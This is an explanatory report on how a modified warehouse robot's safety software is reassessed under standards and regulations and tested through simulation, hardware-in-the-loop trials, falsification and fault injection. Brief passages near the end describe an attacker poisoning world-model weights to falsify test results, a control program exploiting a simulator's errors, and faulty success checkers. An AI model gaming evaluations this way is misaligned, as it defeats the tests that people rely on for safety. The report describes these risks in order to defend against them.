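*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* quotes a passage from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, that requires an impact analysis when a modification affects an earlier phase of the software's development. The analysis must identify the affected modules and the earlier safety activities that engineers have to repeat. For example, a new stop distance changes a safety requirement, so engineers would have to go back to the calculation behind it before repeating the design checks and tests. The standard also requires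 an authorised request that states the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. The organisation responsible for the software does this work, and the standard requires a more independent assessor where the safety requirements are stricter.

ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for manufacturers and another for integrators, who build a working installation around a robot, and both groups must assess the risks. For the reliability of safety functions, it refers to other standards such as ISO 13849-1, which requires an impact analysis after a change to safety-related software. Whoever changes the robot or its installation must therefore check whether the existing assessment still holds. The warehouse robot's base also falls under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, so a change to a detector that serves both arm and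 base may involve both ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4.

The most important law for such a robot in Europe will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended parts of the Machinery Regulation but left that date unchanged.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification after sale or first use is "substantial" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. It must carry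 out the applicable conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the legal requirements, and declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies.

This definition may not cover some dangerous software changes. Suppose the warehouse operator's own engineers cut the stop distance without involving the manufacturer, which may increase the risk of a collision. If the robot then needs an extra laser scanner connected to its safety controls, the modification is probably substantial. But if restoring the old distance would be enough to address the risk, the robot needs no additional protective device, and the operator could argue that the definition does not apply.

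An update that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, but the manufacturer must still keep later robots of the same series in conformity when the design changes. The robot must be able to show which safety software it has installed, and it must collect evidence of changes to that software. It must also keep a log of new versions for five years after each upload.

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body, an officially designated independent assessor, to review the detector if it uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. Under one of the available procedures, the notified body issues a type-examination certificate. The manufacturer must then report any modification that may affect conformity and obtain additional approval, and the notified body repeats the relevant tests where necessary.

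The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning while the robot works would presumably qualify, but one that engineers retrain separately and freeze before release, like the warehouse detector, may not. If the robot falls into none of the listed categories, its manufacturer can carry out the assessment without a notified body.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines "substantial modification" more broadly, as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment, and a company that modifies another company's system in this way takes over the provider's duties. Retraining a detector could fall under this definition if the detector no longer met the accuracy requirement, even if the robot needed no new guard.

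Under the Omnibus, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to machinery, and they do not include the rules on substantial modification. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by a French occupational-safety body, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

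The Commission's additions must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. The quality-management rules include procedures for handling modifications. But the article that requires a new assessment after a substantial modification is not among the rules the additions must reflect. Unless the Commission adds a similar requirement, the machinery rules' narrower definition of substantial modification will determine when a company that modifies someone else's robot has to assess it again.

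For high-risk AI that remains directly under the AI Act, the Omnibus postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under them only if a later modification significantly changes its design.

UN Regulation 156 requires a procedure close to a change impact analysis for software updates in road vehicles and some agricultural vehicles, though it does not apply to warehouse robots. For each update, the manufacturer must determine which other systems depend on the updated one and whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's official approval. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation, but the regulation does not specify a test environment.

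### Approving a range of changes in advance

Since a change in the law in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device, as an alternative to reviewing each significant change separately. For AI-based software, the plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release a modification that follows the plan without a new submission. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

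The FDA does not regulate warehouse robots, but a similar plan could allow engineers to retrain the person detector on new images from the same cameras, as long as each version passed a fixed set of tests. The plan would not cover changes to the stop distance, the cameras or the maximum speed. The engineers could respond quickly when winter clothing or new lighting made workers harder to detect. They would have to set the pass mark before seeing the results, so they could not lower it to suit a version they wanted to release.

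The weakness is that the reviewer approves the plan before the new versions exist. For a numerical setting, the plan can set exact limits, such as a stop distance between 1.5 and 1.8 metres, and the reviewer can examine the whole range. The plan cannot set comparable limits for retraining, because even a small set of new images can change detection in situations that the images do not show. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the tests would catch a dangerous version.

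Small permitted losses can also add up. Suppose the plan lets the share of people the detector misses rise by up to 0.5 percentage points with each update. After ten updates, that share could be 5 percentage points higher than in the version the reviewer originally examined, even though every update followed the plan. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor would prevent this.

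Reviewing every change separately lets the assessor examine the actual new version and its test results, but it takes longer, and robots may keep running a version with a known fault in the meantime. The EU's rules partly combine the two approaches. The AI Act exempts changes that the provider of a continuously learning system set out in advance, if the initial conformity assessment covered them. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned and, unlike the FDA's procedure, does not require an outside body to have approved the plan.

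## Testing with simulated robots and with real hardware on a bench

Many of the tests that the engineers have to repeat must be closed-loop, meaning that the robot's actions affect what it senses next. Each command changes the robot's position, and the next camera image shows the view from there. Recorded images cannot provide this. If the new stop logic brakes late during a replay, the recording continues unchanged, so the engineers cannot tell whether the robot would have hit the worker.

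### One cycle of a simulation

A simulation of the warehouse robot repeats four steps:

1. A physics engine, which is a program that calculates motion, moves the robot and the worker forward by a small amount of time. It updates the robot's speed from the forces on it, then its position from its speed.
2. The simulator produces sensor data for the new positions, such as a camera image with some added noise.
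3. The control software processes the data. The detector looks for people, and the stop logic decides whether to brake.
4. A model of the motors and brakes turns the command into forces, which the physics engine uses in the next cycle.

The length of the simulator's time step can cause an error in the stopping distance. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and decelerating at 1.5 m/s² should stop within 0.75 metres. A physics engine that uses steps of 0.1 seconds and updates speed before position calculates only 0.675 metres. The 7.5-centimetre difference is half of the robot's margin at the new stop distance. With steps of a millisecond, the error is less than a millimetre. *SimFusion* (2026), which combines simple and detailed driving simulators, used steps of 0.15 seconds in one of the detailed ones. That may be short enough for finding failures in driving software, but the warehouse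 testers should check whether a shorter step changes the stopping distance.

Friction is harder to get right because the engineers have to know what the floor is like. A robot cannot brake harder than μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s², so the warehouse robot needs a μ of about 0.15. Suppose the simulator uses 0.5 everywhere, but a sheet of plastic film on the real floor lowers it to 0.12. The real robot brakes at 1.18 m/s² and needs 1.26 metres to stop, including the distance it travels before braking. It hits a standing worker detected 1.2 metres away, although the simulated robot stopped in time.

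Simulated sensor data often lacks the errors found in real data. Singh and colleagues give the examples of motion blur in camera images and laser measurements distorted by reflective surfaces. If the simulator leaves out blur, no number of simulated runs will show that the retrained detector misses people in blurred images.

Simulated people are also too predictable. A scripted worker may walk at a constant speed and never turn back for a forgotten box, as a real one might. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed when it predicts how close a person will come to a stopping robot, which accounts for someone speeding up but not for someone tripping.

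### From simulation to a guarded trial

Each stage of testing replaces part of the model with something real:

| Stage | What is real | Assumption it drops | Faults that first become visible | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The control method, often in a simplified program | The robot's actions do not change what it sees next | Braking too late, or stopping and starting repeatedly | Errors in the simulated world can produce a false pass |
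| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | The control software meant for release, on an ordinary computer | The simplified program behaves like the release | Mismatched units, lost messages, crashes | Commands or login keys may reach live systems |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | The robot's computer, and sometimes its sensors, motors or brakes | The software runs as fast on the robot as on the test computer | Slow processing, overheating, late brake signals | Moving parts can injure people or break equipment |
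| Guarded trial | The whole robot in the real warehouse, with limits on what it may do | The modelled warehouse matches the real one | Reflections, slippery patches, unexpected habits of workers | The robot can hurt workers, and its cameras record them |

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) tests differ in how much hardware they include. Testers can send simulated images directly to the robot's computer, which leaves out the camera. Or they can point the real camera at a screen, which also tests the lens and exposure control, although a screen cannot reproduce the brightness range of a real aisle. For brake tests, a second motor on the bench can imitate the momentum of the loaded robot.

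The simulator in a HIL test must run in real time. If images are due every 100 milliseconds but the simulator needs 150 to produce each one, the robot's computer receives them late, and the testers may blame the detector. Singh and colleagues warn that unsynchronised simulators can also put events in the wrong order.

Earlier stages of testing remain necessary even when later ones follow. Singh and colleagues point out that engineers cannot reconstruct a software race (a fault that depends on which program finishes first) from a field trial if nobody logged it. Later stages are needed too, because a repeatable simulation cannot show how quickly a physical relay opens.

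### How a slow detector lengthens the stopping distance

The earlier calculations for the warehouse robot assumed that the worker stands still. A worker who walks towards the robot keeps getting closer while the robot reacts and brakes, so the distance at which the robot must detect them is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + margin.

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r the robot's. T_r is the reaction time from sensing to braking, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking.

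Suppose the base is parked and the arm swings a box towards an approaching worker. The arm has its own camera and a small computer that runs the same detector as the base. In this invented example, the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves at 1.0 metres per second. Once the arm starts braking, it takes 0.30 seconds to stop and travels 0.15 metres. The margin is 0.20 metres. The engineers planned for a reaction time of 0.10 seconds, but the arm's computer takes 0.25 seconds with the new detector.

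| Part of the distance | Planned reaction time, 0.10 s | Actual reaction time, 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's movement, v_h(T_r + T_s) | 0.64 m | 0.88 m |
| Arm's movement before braking, v_r·T_r | 0.10 m | 0.25 m |
| Arm's movement while braking, B | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total, S | 1.09 m | 1.48 m |

The extra 0.15 seconds add 39 centimetres, because the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second. If the arm begins to react when the worker is 1.09 metres away, it is still moving at about 0.36 metres per second when they meet.

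By the same formula, neither the driving base's new stop distance of 1.2 metres nor the old one of 1.5 is enough at full speed when a worker is approaching. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and its original brakes, the base would need 2.97 metres, even without a margin. With the new stop distance, it would have to slow to 0.6 metres per second wherever someone may walk towards it, and it would still have no margin.

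#### The formula in the current ISO standards

The formula is a shortened version of the one in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the full version, which divides the margin into an intrusion distance (how far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it) and two allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The researchers assumed a person's speed of only 0.8 metres per second because their workspace was small. In the arm example, that assumption would reduce S from 1.09 metres to 0.77, so the assumed walking speed needs as much justification as the measured reaction time.

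According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formulas from ISO/TS 15066 are now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. The annex is normative, meaning binding. The standard's scope excludes the mobility of robots on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025), so Annex L is relevant to the arm on the parked base, but the standard does not cover the hazards of the base driving around.

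ISO 13855:2024, a general standard on where to place safeguards, now includes a calculation for moving machines. Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), which republishes an explanation by the safety-equipment maker Pilz, gives it as

S = K·T + D_DS + S_M + Z.

K is the person's speed (1.6 metres per second for walking), and T is the total time until the machine has stopped. D_DS is the reaching distance, Z covers other allowances, and S_M is the machine's movement. For a machine that moves at a constant speed v₀ and then brakes with deceleration d for time t_m, S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m². With the arm's planned reaction time, S_M is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 metres, the same as the arm's movement before and during braking in the shorter formula. The total is again 1.09 metres, provided the margin covers D_DS and Z.

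The newer standard adds a term for a machine that is still accelerating when it detects the person. If the arm were accelerating at 1 m/s² during the 0.25 seconds, the term would add 3 centimetres. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall (ISO, 2024). A worker running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.65 metres before the arm with the slow detector stopped, compared with 0.88 metres at walking speed.

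A fixed safety distance based on the worst case can stop a robot more often than necessary. The manufacturing robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recalculates the distance for each part of its arm every 0.1 seconds, so the protected zone shrinks when the arm slows down. Production still took 11 per cent longer than with no safety stops. The reaction time also has to include the interval between calculations, because someone may step into the zone just after a calculation.

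#### Why the simulator misses the delay

Many simulators have their own clock, which need not advance while the control software is calculating. In *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026), the simulator lets every ready program finish its work before moving the clock to the next scheduled event. By default, a calculation therefore takes no simulated time, whether the processor needs 0.01 seconds or 10 seconds for it.

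If the engineers test the arm in such a simulator and enter the planned reaction time of 0.10 seconds as a fixed delay, the simulated arm brakes after 0.10 seconds and stops in time, however slow the new detector is. A SIL test that follows a real clock can also miss the fault if it runs on a workstation much faster than the arm's computer.

A HIL test finds it. The testers connect the arm's own computer to a real-time simulator and give the computer its normal workload. They record when the simulated worker comes within the stop distance and when the computer sends the brake signal. The time between the two, plus the delay of any hardware they left out, gives a reaction time of 0.25 seconds instead of 0.10.

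Tests with the complete machine can show how long each stage of a safety stop takes. The trial plan in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls for 20 to 30 trials of each scenario, such as a person stepping in while the robot walks or picks up a cube. The safety controller's signals, the robot's logs and high-speed video share a time base, so the researchers can separately measure the time taken by detection, the wireless stop message and the mechanical stop.

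They report the best, average and worst results. The average is not enough for a stop distance, since about half of all stops may be longer. ISO defines response time using the maximum, and Pilz says to use the highest of ten measurements of total stopping time. Even so, ten or thirty trials can easily miss a delay that occurs once in a thousand stops.

Once the testers have measured the delay, they can add it to the simulator. Sagmeister and colleagues provide a setting that delays each message by a chosen time. The testers could use it to run thousands of simulated stops with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, or to find the longest delay the arm can tolerate.

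### When the same test gives different results

Small variations in timing can also change the outcome of a simulated run. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a planner calculates a command every 20 milliseconds from the detector's latest output. In one run, the detector finishes in time and the planner uses the third camera image. In another, the detector takes slightly longer, so the planner uses the second. If the command based on the second image causes a collision, it may not recur when an engineer repeats the test.

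Testers call a test flaky when its result varies between runs of the same software under the same conditions. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) traces this variation to sources including rounding in the physics calculations, programs that run in parallel, and message delays. The robot's software may also make random choices.

Studies of driving simulators have found very different rates of flakiness. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. Valle and colleagues cite a study by Amini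 and colleagues in which "soft" flakiness affected between 4 and 68 per cent of tests, depending on the setup, and "hard" flakiness up to 74 per cent. Repeating the tests in that study also changed the number of failures found.

These percentages depend on the simulator, the driving software and the definition, so they do not predict the rate the warehouse testers will see. They do show that a single run is weak evidence about a modification. If the old version passes a test once and the new version fails it once, the new code may not be the cause.

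The software under test, rather than the simulator, can be the reason a failure is hard to reproduce. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and could not fully reproduce many of the failures. The researchers attributed this mainly to Apollo. They also noticed that the simulator slowed down during long series of tests, which suggests restarting it regularly.

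#### Making the simulation repeatable

One remedy is to fix the order and timing of every calculation. Sagmeister and colleagues put all the robot's programs into a single process, where they run one at a time. They tested this with a set of programs designed to produce a different final result if anything ran in a different order. They ran the set 100 times on each of six processors, and all 600 results were identical.

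Another test used KISS-ICP, a program that estimates a vehicle's position from laser scans. In ordinary ROS 2, its accuracy was the same in every run on one processor but varied noticeably on two others. On a weak ARM chip, the program could not keep up with the data and its position estimate failed. In the new simulator, results were identical across all runs and all the tested hardware. This is useful for comparing two versions of a program, but it hides that the ARM chip is too slow for the job.

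Huang and colleagues instead give each program fixed times for reading its inputs and releasing its outputs. In their example, the detector reads an image at 30 milliseconds and always releases its result at 55, even if it finishes earlier. The result reaches the planner at 59, in time for the command at 60. Because the dependencies between calculations are known in advance, the simulator can run independent calculations in parallel. On 256 processor cores, this was up to 228 times faster than running everything in sequence.

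This method can also give a false pass if the fixed times are wrong. If the engineers allow the detector 100 milliseconds but it needs 250 on the arm's computer, the simulation will repeat the false pass on every run. The engineers need to measure the longest delay on the real hardware before choosing the fixed times.

The physics engine may also need to be made repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026) adds repeatable physics steps to the robot simulator Gazebo. The researchers trained a hovering controller five times with the same random seed, and the five learning curves coincided. With five different seeds, the curves differed substantially. All the runs used the same hardware, so the experiment does not show that another computer would give the same result.

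#### Repeating tests and comparing simulators

Testers can also accept the variation, running the old and new versions many times and comparing how often each one fails. This takes longer, but it can reveal rare timing faults that a simulator with a fixed order may never produce.

Valle and colleagues make rare failures easier to study by shortening the test. Their method removes parts of a failing test, runs the shorter version several times, and keeps it if the same kind of failure still occurs with similar statistics. They tried it on a simulated rover in Gazebo and on software that assigns lifts to passengers. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because the removed events had added random variation. In the warehouse, an hour-long run that ends in a late stop might shrink to the few seconds in which a worker appears while the planner is busy.

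Testers can also compare several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes tests that have the same outcome in different simulators, on the theory that these are less likely to be flaky. *SimFusion* reran scenarios in the detailed simulator when results were inconsistent. However, two simulators can give the same result because they contain the same mistake. For example, if both model the floor as dry, neither will show the collision on the plastic film.

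### Realistic pictures and realistic forces

A learned world model can simulate a warehouse in place of a physics engine. It is a neural network trained on past examples to predict what will happen next. In the video version, the network receives recent images and the robot's action, and generates the next images. The control software responds to those images with a new action, which is fed back into the network.

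*Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains the appeal of video models over physics engines, which require engineers to rebuild each real location by hand and make soft objects difficult to model. In a warehouse, these objects would include loose clothing and sagging cardboard. *WorldGym* (2025) runs robot control programs inside a video model and uses a second AI model to assess from the generated video whether the robot completed its task.

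Jeon and Ye (2026) use a similar method in *RoboWorld* and report a correlation of 0.989 with evaluations on real robots. However, their scores measure progress on tasks, so they can miss safety failures, such as a robot putting a box in the right place while pressing too hard on someone's hand.

Little can be learned about contact forces from images. Suppose an arm with an effective mass m of 10 kilograms touches a fixed object at a speed v of 0.3 metres per second. If the contact behaves like a spring with stiffness k, the peak force is v√(mk) and the surface compresses by v√(m/k). At a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the force is 95 newtons and the compression is 9.5 millimetres. At 90,000 newtons per metre, the force is 285 newtons and the compression is 3.2 millimetres. The force triples, but the visible difference is only about 6 millimetres, roughly one pixel at 5 millimetres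 per pixel. A video model could therefore produce convincing images of either contact without learning the correct force.

Singh and colleagues note that generated contacts need not obey conservation laws or the limits of the robot's motors. Cosmos, a family of world models from the chip maker NVIDIA, reportedly has inaccuracies in scenes with a lot of contact.

Physics engines can also get contact wrong, but their errors are easier to find. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that engineers can usually trace an error in an engine to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting, while an error in a learned model is spread across its weights. If a simulated gripper is too soft, testers can press the real one against a force sensor and correct the stiffness in the simulation. Retraining a world model to fix its prediction of one contact may change its predictions of others, just as retraining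 the person detector can make it miss a crouching worker.

For the warehouse tests, a combination may work better. *Physical AI* describes tools that compute motion with a physics engine and use a learned model only to produce the images. One of them, Cosmos-Transfer, turns a simulator's outlines and depth maps into realistic video. The testers would know the exact distance between robot and worker from the engine, and could change the lighting or the clutter on the shelves. They would still need to check that the learned model had not moved or erased the worker in the images, because the test would otherwise count a detector failure when there was no worker in the image to detect.

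The world model's weights become part of the test environment, so testers should record their hash and where they came from. Singh and colleagues warn that an attacker who poisons these weights can falsify a result without changing the robot's software. Engineers should also avoid testing a new version in the world model they trained it in. *Physical AI* warns that a control program can learn to exploit the model's errors, such as a generated box that never slips from the gripper, and the test would then reward behaviour that fails with a real box.

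## Choosing test cases and injecting faults

A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight, but the testers have to decide which situations to run and what counts as a pass. They start from the hazards and the robot's operating conditions, which are the places, speeds, people, objects and weather for which the robot is meant to be safe.

### From a hazard to a test scenario

The testers start with a hazard, such as the warehouse robot driving into a worker, and list what could cause it. The detector might miss the worker, the stop command might arrive late, or the brakes might be too weak. For each cause, they look for operating conditions that make it more likely. For instance, a detector may miss someone who crouches in dim light, so one scenario has the robot driving down an aisle at night while a worker crouches beside a pallet. The testers then choose what to vary, such as the worker's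 position, the light level and the robot's speed, and give each a range.

The number of runs grows quickly as test conditions are combined. *PopNavShift* (2026), a test of robots among pedestrians, combines five types of encounter with four path widths, three crowd densities and two robot speeds. That would make 120 combinations, but head-on encounters always have a single pedestrian, which leaves 104. Each combination has three starting arrangements, making 312 episodes. The study replayed every episode with each pairing of eight pedestrian populations, which behave differently, and three robot controllers, for a total of 7,488 runs.

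Thousands of runs can still leave out the dangerous event. Suppose the warehouse testers simulate a worker crossing the aisle, with ten values each for the worker's speed, the starting point, the light and the robot's speed. If each of the 10,000 runs ends when the robot has stopped, the testers never see it restart. The robot might set off again as soon as the worker leaves the camera's view, even if the worker is standing beside a wheel, and trying a hundred values for each quantity would not reveal this.

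### Pass criteria for a robot with many acceptable behaviours

The robot can safely stop for a worker, slow down or steer around them, so the testers cannot compare its path with a single correct one. Instead, they set limits that every acceptable behaviour must stay within, such as a minimum distance from people, a maximum speed near them and a maximum contact force.

*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of fault injection on simulated robot arms, expresses such limits as conditions that must hold throughout a run. It checks separately whether the robot completed its task. In 82 of the 515 valid tests its method produced, the robot completed the task but broke a safety requirement on the way. In one example, one arm let go of an object before the other was ready to take it.

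Tests still need a separate criterion for completing the task, because a robot that never moves would respect every safety limit. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, tested ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. They counted successful trips, safety stops and timeouts separately to distinguish overcautious behaviour from safe and useful behaviour.

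The program that checks the criteria can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of such checkers, describes one for a bottle-shaking task that reports success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 centimetres, even if the robot never shakes it. A warehouse checker might measure distance from the centre of the robot's base and ignore its outstretched arm.

A checker that examines only the logged positions might miss a violation between two log entries. If the log has an entry every 0.1 seconds, a robot and a worker who approach each other at 3.1 metres per second get 31 centimetres closer between entries. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated eye surgery with a checker that examines the straight line between consecutive needle positions as well as the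 positions themselves.

### Metamorphic tests

Testers may know how two movements should compare even when nobody can define the correct movement. A metamorphic test runs the robot twice, with one change to the input, and checks whether the two movements compare as expected. For example, if the robot stops for a worker in a blue vest, it should also stop when the vest is green.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, used this method on five vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The robot's path should have stayed much the same when the researchers replaced a word in the instruction with a synonym, added an object away from the target, or changed the brightness slightly. The path should have changed when they moved the target object or told the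 robot not to do the task.

The researchers started with 1,864 simulated runs that had passed an ordinary check of the task, and made five variants of each. The 9,320 comparisons took about 61 hours of graphics-processor time. The ordinary check failed 4,295 variants. The metamorphic tests flagged another 3,527 with a tolerance of 0.1 metres between paths, but only another 882 with a tolerance of 0.3 metres. Some of the failures the ordinary check missed were collisions or unstable movements. Others may have been harmless detours, and the researchers treat a violation only as a potential fault.

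They chose the tolerances from the spread of distances in a preliminary analysis. For the warehouse robot, the safety margin is a better basis. The testers could require the robot to stop within 5 centimetres of the same place whatever the colour of the worker's vest. They would still need the absolute distance limit, because a detector that misses the worker in both vests passes the metamorphic test by giving consistent results.

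### Turning the stop rule into a number

A plain pass or fail does not show how close the robot came to failing. Testers can get this from the distance rule by calculating

score = the smallest value, while the robot moves, of (actual distance − required distance).

The required distance between the arm on the parked base and the approaching worker is 1.09 metres with the planned reaction time. At three successive moments before the arm starts to react, the worker is 1.30, 1.15 and 1.02 metres away. Subtracting the required distance gives +0.21, +0.06 and −0.07 metres. The score is the lowest of these, −0.07 metres, which is a violation. The average, +0.07 metres, would hide the violation.

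The score can be negative even if the arm never touches the worker. For example, if the arm starts to react at 1.02 metres, it stops 13 centimetres from the worker instead of the intended 20. Once a stop has begun, the testers reduce the required distance to what the rest of the stop needs, because otherwise every normal stop would count as a violation. They also ignore moments when the robot is stationary, because a worker may walk up to a parked robot.

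The required distance has to reflect the measured reaction time. With the slow detector, the required distance was 1.48 metres, which makes the score −0.46. A tester who kept using the planned value would have passed any run in which the worker came no closer than 1.09 metres before the arm reacted.

### Searching for a failure

In a method called falsification, an optimiser can use the score to search for a failure. It runs a few scenarios, keeps those with the lowest scores, changes them slightly and runs them again. For example, a scenario in which a worker walks at 1.2 metres per second might score +0.30. If the worker walks at 1.5 metres per second, the score falls to +0.12, and if a shelf also hides the worker until the last moment, it falls to −0.04, which is a failure. The optimiser finds this combination by following the falling score, whereas random testing would have to find it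 by chance.

At ANYbotics, Khatiri and colleagues scored each test by the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle. Starting from five simple layouts, their optimiser moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to reduce that distance. It generated 429 tests for an experimental navigation program. The robot reached its goal in 40.3 per cent of them, and its safety layer stopped it in another 42.2 per cent. The robot had particular trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres.

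A newer program succeeded in 71.2 per cent of the same tests, but the optimiser had designed those tests around the older program's weaknesses. In 422 new tests that the optimiser generated to target the newer program, the success rate was 68.3 per cent and safety stops rose from 7.7 to 11.1 per cent. Connecting the tool to ANYbotics' software took three months, with the lead developer spending about 80 per cent of his time on it. The study did not include random layouts for comparison, so it does not show how many of the failures were due to the search.

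An optimiser can also get stuck near one kind of failure and miss others. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the assurance company DNV, describes a way to reduce this risk. Testers update a statistical model after each result to predict where safe behaviour becomes unsafe. They run more cases near that boundary but draw some from ordinary operation, in case the model is wrong. *ROBOGATE* (2026) also concentrates on the boundary, to map where a robot fails instead of finding only its worst case. Because these methods seek out failures, the share of failed tests is not the robot's failure rate in normal use.

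#### Adaptive stress testing

The test case with the lowest score may be a situation that almost never happens, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied this method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most probable ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

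maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E.

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is the disturbance that the search program chooses, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. After each step, the simulator returns the step's probability and whether a failure has occurred. The search program uses reinforcement learning. It tries many sequences of disturbances and, among those that end in failure, receives a higher reward for the more probable ones.

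Suppose one simulated collision happens only if a worker sprints out from behind a shelf, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. In another, the worker walks normally but two camera images in a row arrive late. If each delay has a probability of 1 in 100 and they are independent, this collision has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Adaptive stress testing would rank the second collision higher because it is ten times more likely. The second also points to a fault that engineers can fix. However, the ranking depends on accurate probabilities. If delays tend to come in bursts, the probability of two in a row is much higher than 1 in 10,000.

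*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same kind. When the search included knowledge about driving, it found a wider range of failures. In the warehouse, the testers could penalise collisions in which a worker appears 30 centimetres in front of a robot moving at full speed. But they should keep a record of these cases, because if workers can appear that close at a blind corner, the robot should slow down there.

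### Injecting faults

The searches so far vary the robot's surroundings. In fault injection, testers deliberately break part of the robot, or make it appear broken, to see how the rest responds. For the warehouse robot, they could test five faults:

| Fault | How the testers create it | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | Keep sending the last good image | Time until the robot brakes, and how far it travels first |
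| Late message | Hold back the stop command for a set time | The actual delay, and the longest delay at which the robot still stops in time |
| Lost network | Disconnect the order server during a trip | Whether the robot still stops for people, and whether it follows outdated orders after reconnecting |
| Weak brake | Reduce the braking force in the simulator or on a test bench | Stopping distance, and whether the robot reports the problem |
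| Crashed process | Terminate the person detector while the robot is driving | Time until the robot brakes, and whether it stays stopped until someone approves a restart |

In ROS 2, testers can create several of these faults without editing the software under test. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) places an extra program between a sensor and the programs that read it. The extra program can corrupt, delay or withhold messages, and a separate script simulates crashes by terminating programs. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), which concerns a self-driving race car, sets faults for individual message fields. For instance, multiplying a speed reading by zero imitates a sensor stuck at zero.

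A frozen camera can be more dangerous than a dead one, because the robot keeps receiving plausible images. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) simulates a silent camera failure by repeating the last healthy image. If the warehouse software reacts only after three repeated images, 100 milliseconds apart, it loses 0.3 seconds. If a worker appears at the stop distance just as the camera freezes, that delay is three times the robot's reserve.

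The timing of a fault also matters. *LAST-V2X* (2026) tests vehicles that receive traffic-light signals by radio. A vehicle may drive through a red light if the signal freezes on green, but it typically stops safely if the freeze starts when the light turns red, because it keeps receiving yellow. The warehouse testers should therefore freeze the camera just before a worker comes into view, so that the last image shows an empty aisle.

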